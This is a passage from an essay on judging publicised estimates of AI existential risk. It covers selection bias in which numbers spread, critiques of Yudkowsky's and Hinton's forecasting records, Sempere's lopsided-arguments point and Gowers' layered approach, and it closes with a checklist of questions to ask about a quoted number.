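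That finding was an average over a group, so it can't show that any particular famous person is wrong, and it came from questions that were answered within years. It also fits Hinton better than Hubinger, because Hinton was famous before he gave a number, whereas Hubinger became widely known outside the field because of his. But journalists and social media users choose which numbers to repeat as well as which people to quote. If a colleague of Hubinger's had written that night that the risk was about 1%, it's hard to imagine millions of people sharing it. So even if AI researchers' estimates are right on average, the ones the public hears about will be too extreme.

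Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the most detailed attempt to check a prominent pessimist's record. Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought many effective altruists were giving Yudkowsky's estimates a lot of weight because he had been thinking about AI risk for so long. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record didn't justify this.

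Garfinkel gave several examples. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that would surpass humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that a small project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Since then, most progress has come from large companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Garfinkel was saying that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's arguments extra credit for being his, but he wasn't asking anyone to ignore them.

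Many readers replied that Garfinkel had chosen the examples selectively. Two dated from Yudkowsky's youth, and he had long since disowned his early writings. The list also left out his biggest success, taking the dangers of AI seriously many years before most researchers did. Others disputed the 2008 example, because Hanson had expected progress to come from many specialised systems, and general learning methods turned out to be much more powerful. Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He thought people should ask whose outlook has led to good decisions, and Yudkowsky's had led people to start working on AI safety early.

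The complaint about selection is fair if the question is how good a forecaster Yudkowsky is. Three failures in three predictions would be a terrible record, but three in forty might be an excellent one, and nobody has made the full list. The complaint is a weaker answer to Garfinkel's claim, because someone who wants to defer heavily to Yudkowsky needs a positive reason to trust his forecasts, and an unknown success rate doesn't provide one. The failures are also relevant because they were confident predictions that a technology would soon transform or destroy the world, which is the kind of prediction he is making now. However, evidence since 2022 has favored him on one forecast. He had told the Open Philanthropy forecasters that a median of 2050 for AGI was too late, and he was probably right.

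The same caution applies to Hinton's mistake about radiologists. A critic who mentions only that mistake is also being selective, because Hinton kept working on neural networks through decades when most of his field had given up on them.

### Which arguments anyone has looked for

Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting team whose record Alexander relied on, warns in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that selection affects the arguments as well as the people, so a reader can't avoid it by weighing the arguments alone. He says that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against, because people who hear the case and think it's nonsense go on to do something else.

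Some of his teammates compared this with Christian apologetics. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a newcomer who reads both sides will find that Christians have an answer to every objection. The teammates also pointed out that defenders of evolution have similarly thorough answers to creationists, and evolution is true. So the fact that an argument is unanswered is weak evidence for it until you know how hard anyone has tried to answer it.

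Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and ten that it won't, and each should raise or lower your odds by a factor of 1.5. If you start at 5% and hear all twenty, you should end at 5%. But if people have worked out eight of the arguments that it will and only three of the arguments that it won't, you'll end at about 29% even if you weigh all eleven correctly.

Sempere also noticed that people often become more worried about AI after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. His distrust is partly personal, because he had a bad experience with a rationality camp for teenagers. He says he is reacting to views he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds.

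Sempere's p(doom) is about 10%. He wrote his essay to argue against people who say 80% or more, including someone he met at a party who gave doom by 2070 a 96% chance and had scored badly on a calibration test. Hubinger gives the same number as Sempere, but for a question that runs only to 2036 rather than 2070.

People can think through the risk of extinction themselves instead of adopting someone else's estimate, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers has tried to do. He decided he ought to think harder about it when he became an adviser to a new AI safety institute, and in October 2026 he published an account of how far he had got. Gowers says he had been avoiding the subject because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he would have if he became convinced. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it without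 becoming a vegetarian.

Gowers thinks of the debate as having layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to everybody, the next is the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Nobody released the recording, and Gowers suspects this was because he had offered little beyond the bottom layer. He says he is far too uncertain about the risk to try to persuade readers of any particular view. He only hopes that people who dismiss it for bottom-layer reasons will learn the standard replies and look for answers to them.

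Gowers did defer to other people, but only about what deserved his attention. He decided to investigate because many very intelligent people were more worried than he was and had thought about it more. This kind of deference is much safer than copying a p(doom), because if the worried people are wrong, he has lost some time but still has his own judgment. Sempere's problem still applies, though, because Gowers organised his thoughts around the book by Soares and Yudkowsky and so has been working through one side's arguments. Most people also don't have his training or the time to do the same.

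### Questions to ask about a quoted number

A reader who has only a few minutes can still ask some questions:

- Did this person give the number, or did a headline writer combine two people's statements? The original post or interview usually takes a minute to find.
- What exactly would happen, by what year, and does the estimate assume that someone builds a particular kind of AI first?
- Has the person already adjusted the number for other people's opinions?
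- Which part of the estimate does this person know about at first hand? Trust them more on that part, and look for someone else on the rest.
- What did it cost them to say it, and what might they gain?
- What else have they predicted, and did whoever compiled the list want them to look good or bad?
- Would you have heard about the number if it had been ten times lower?
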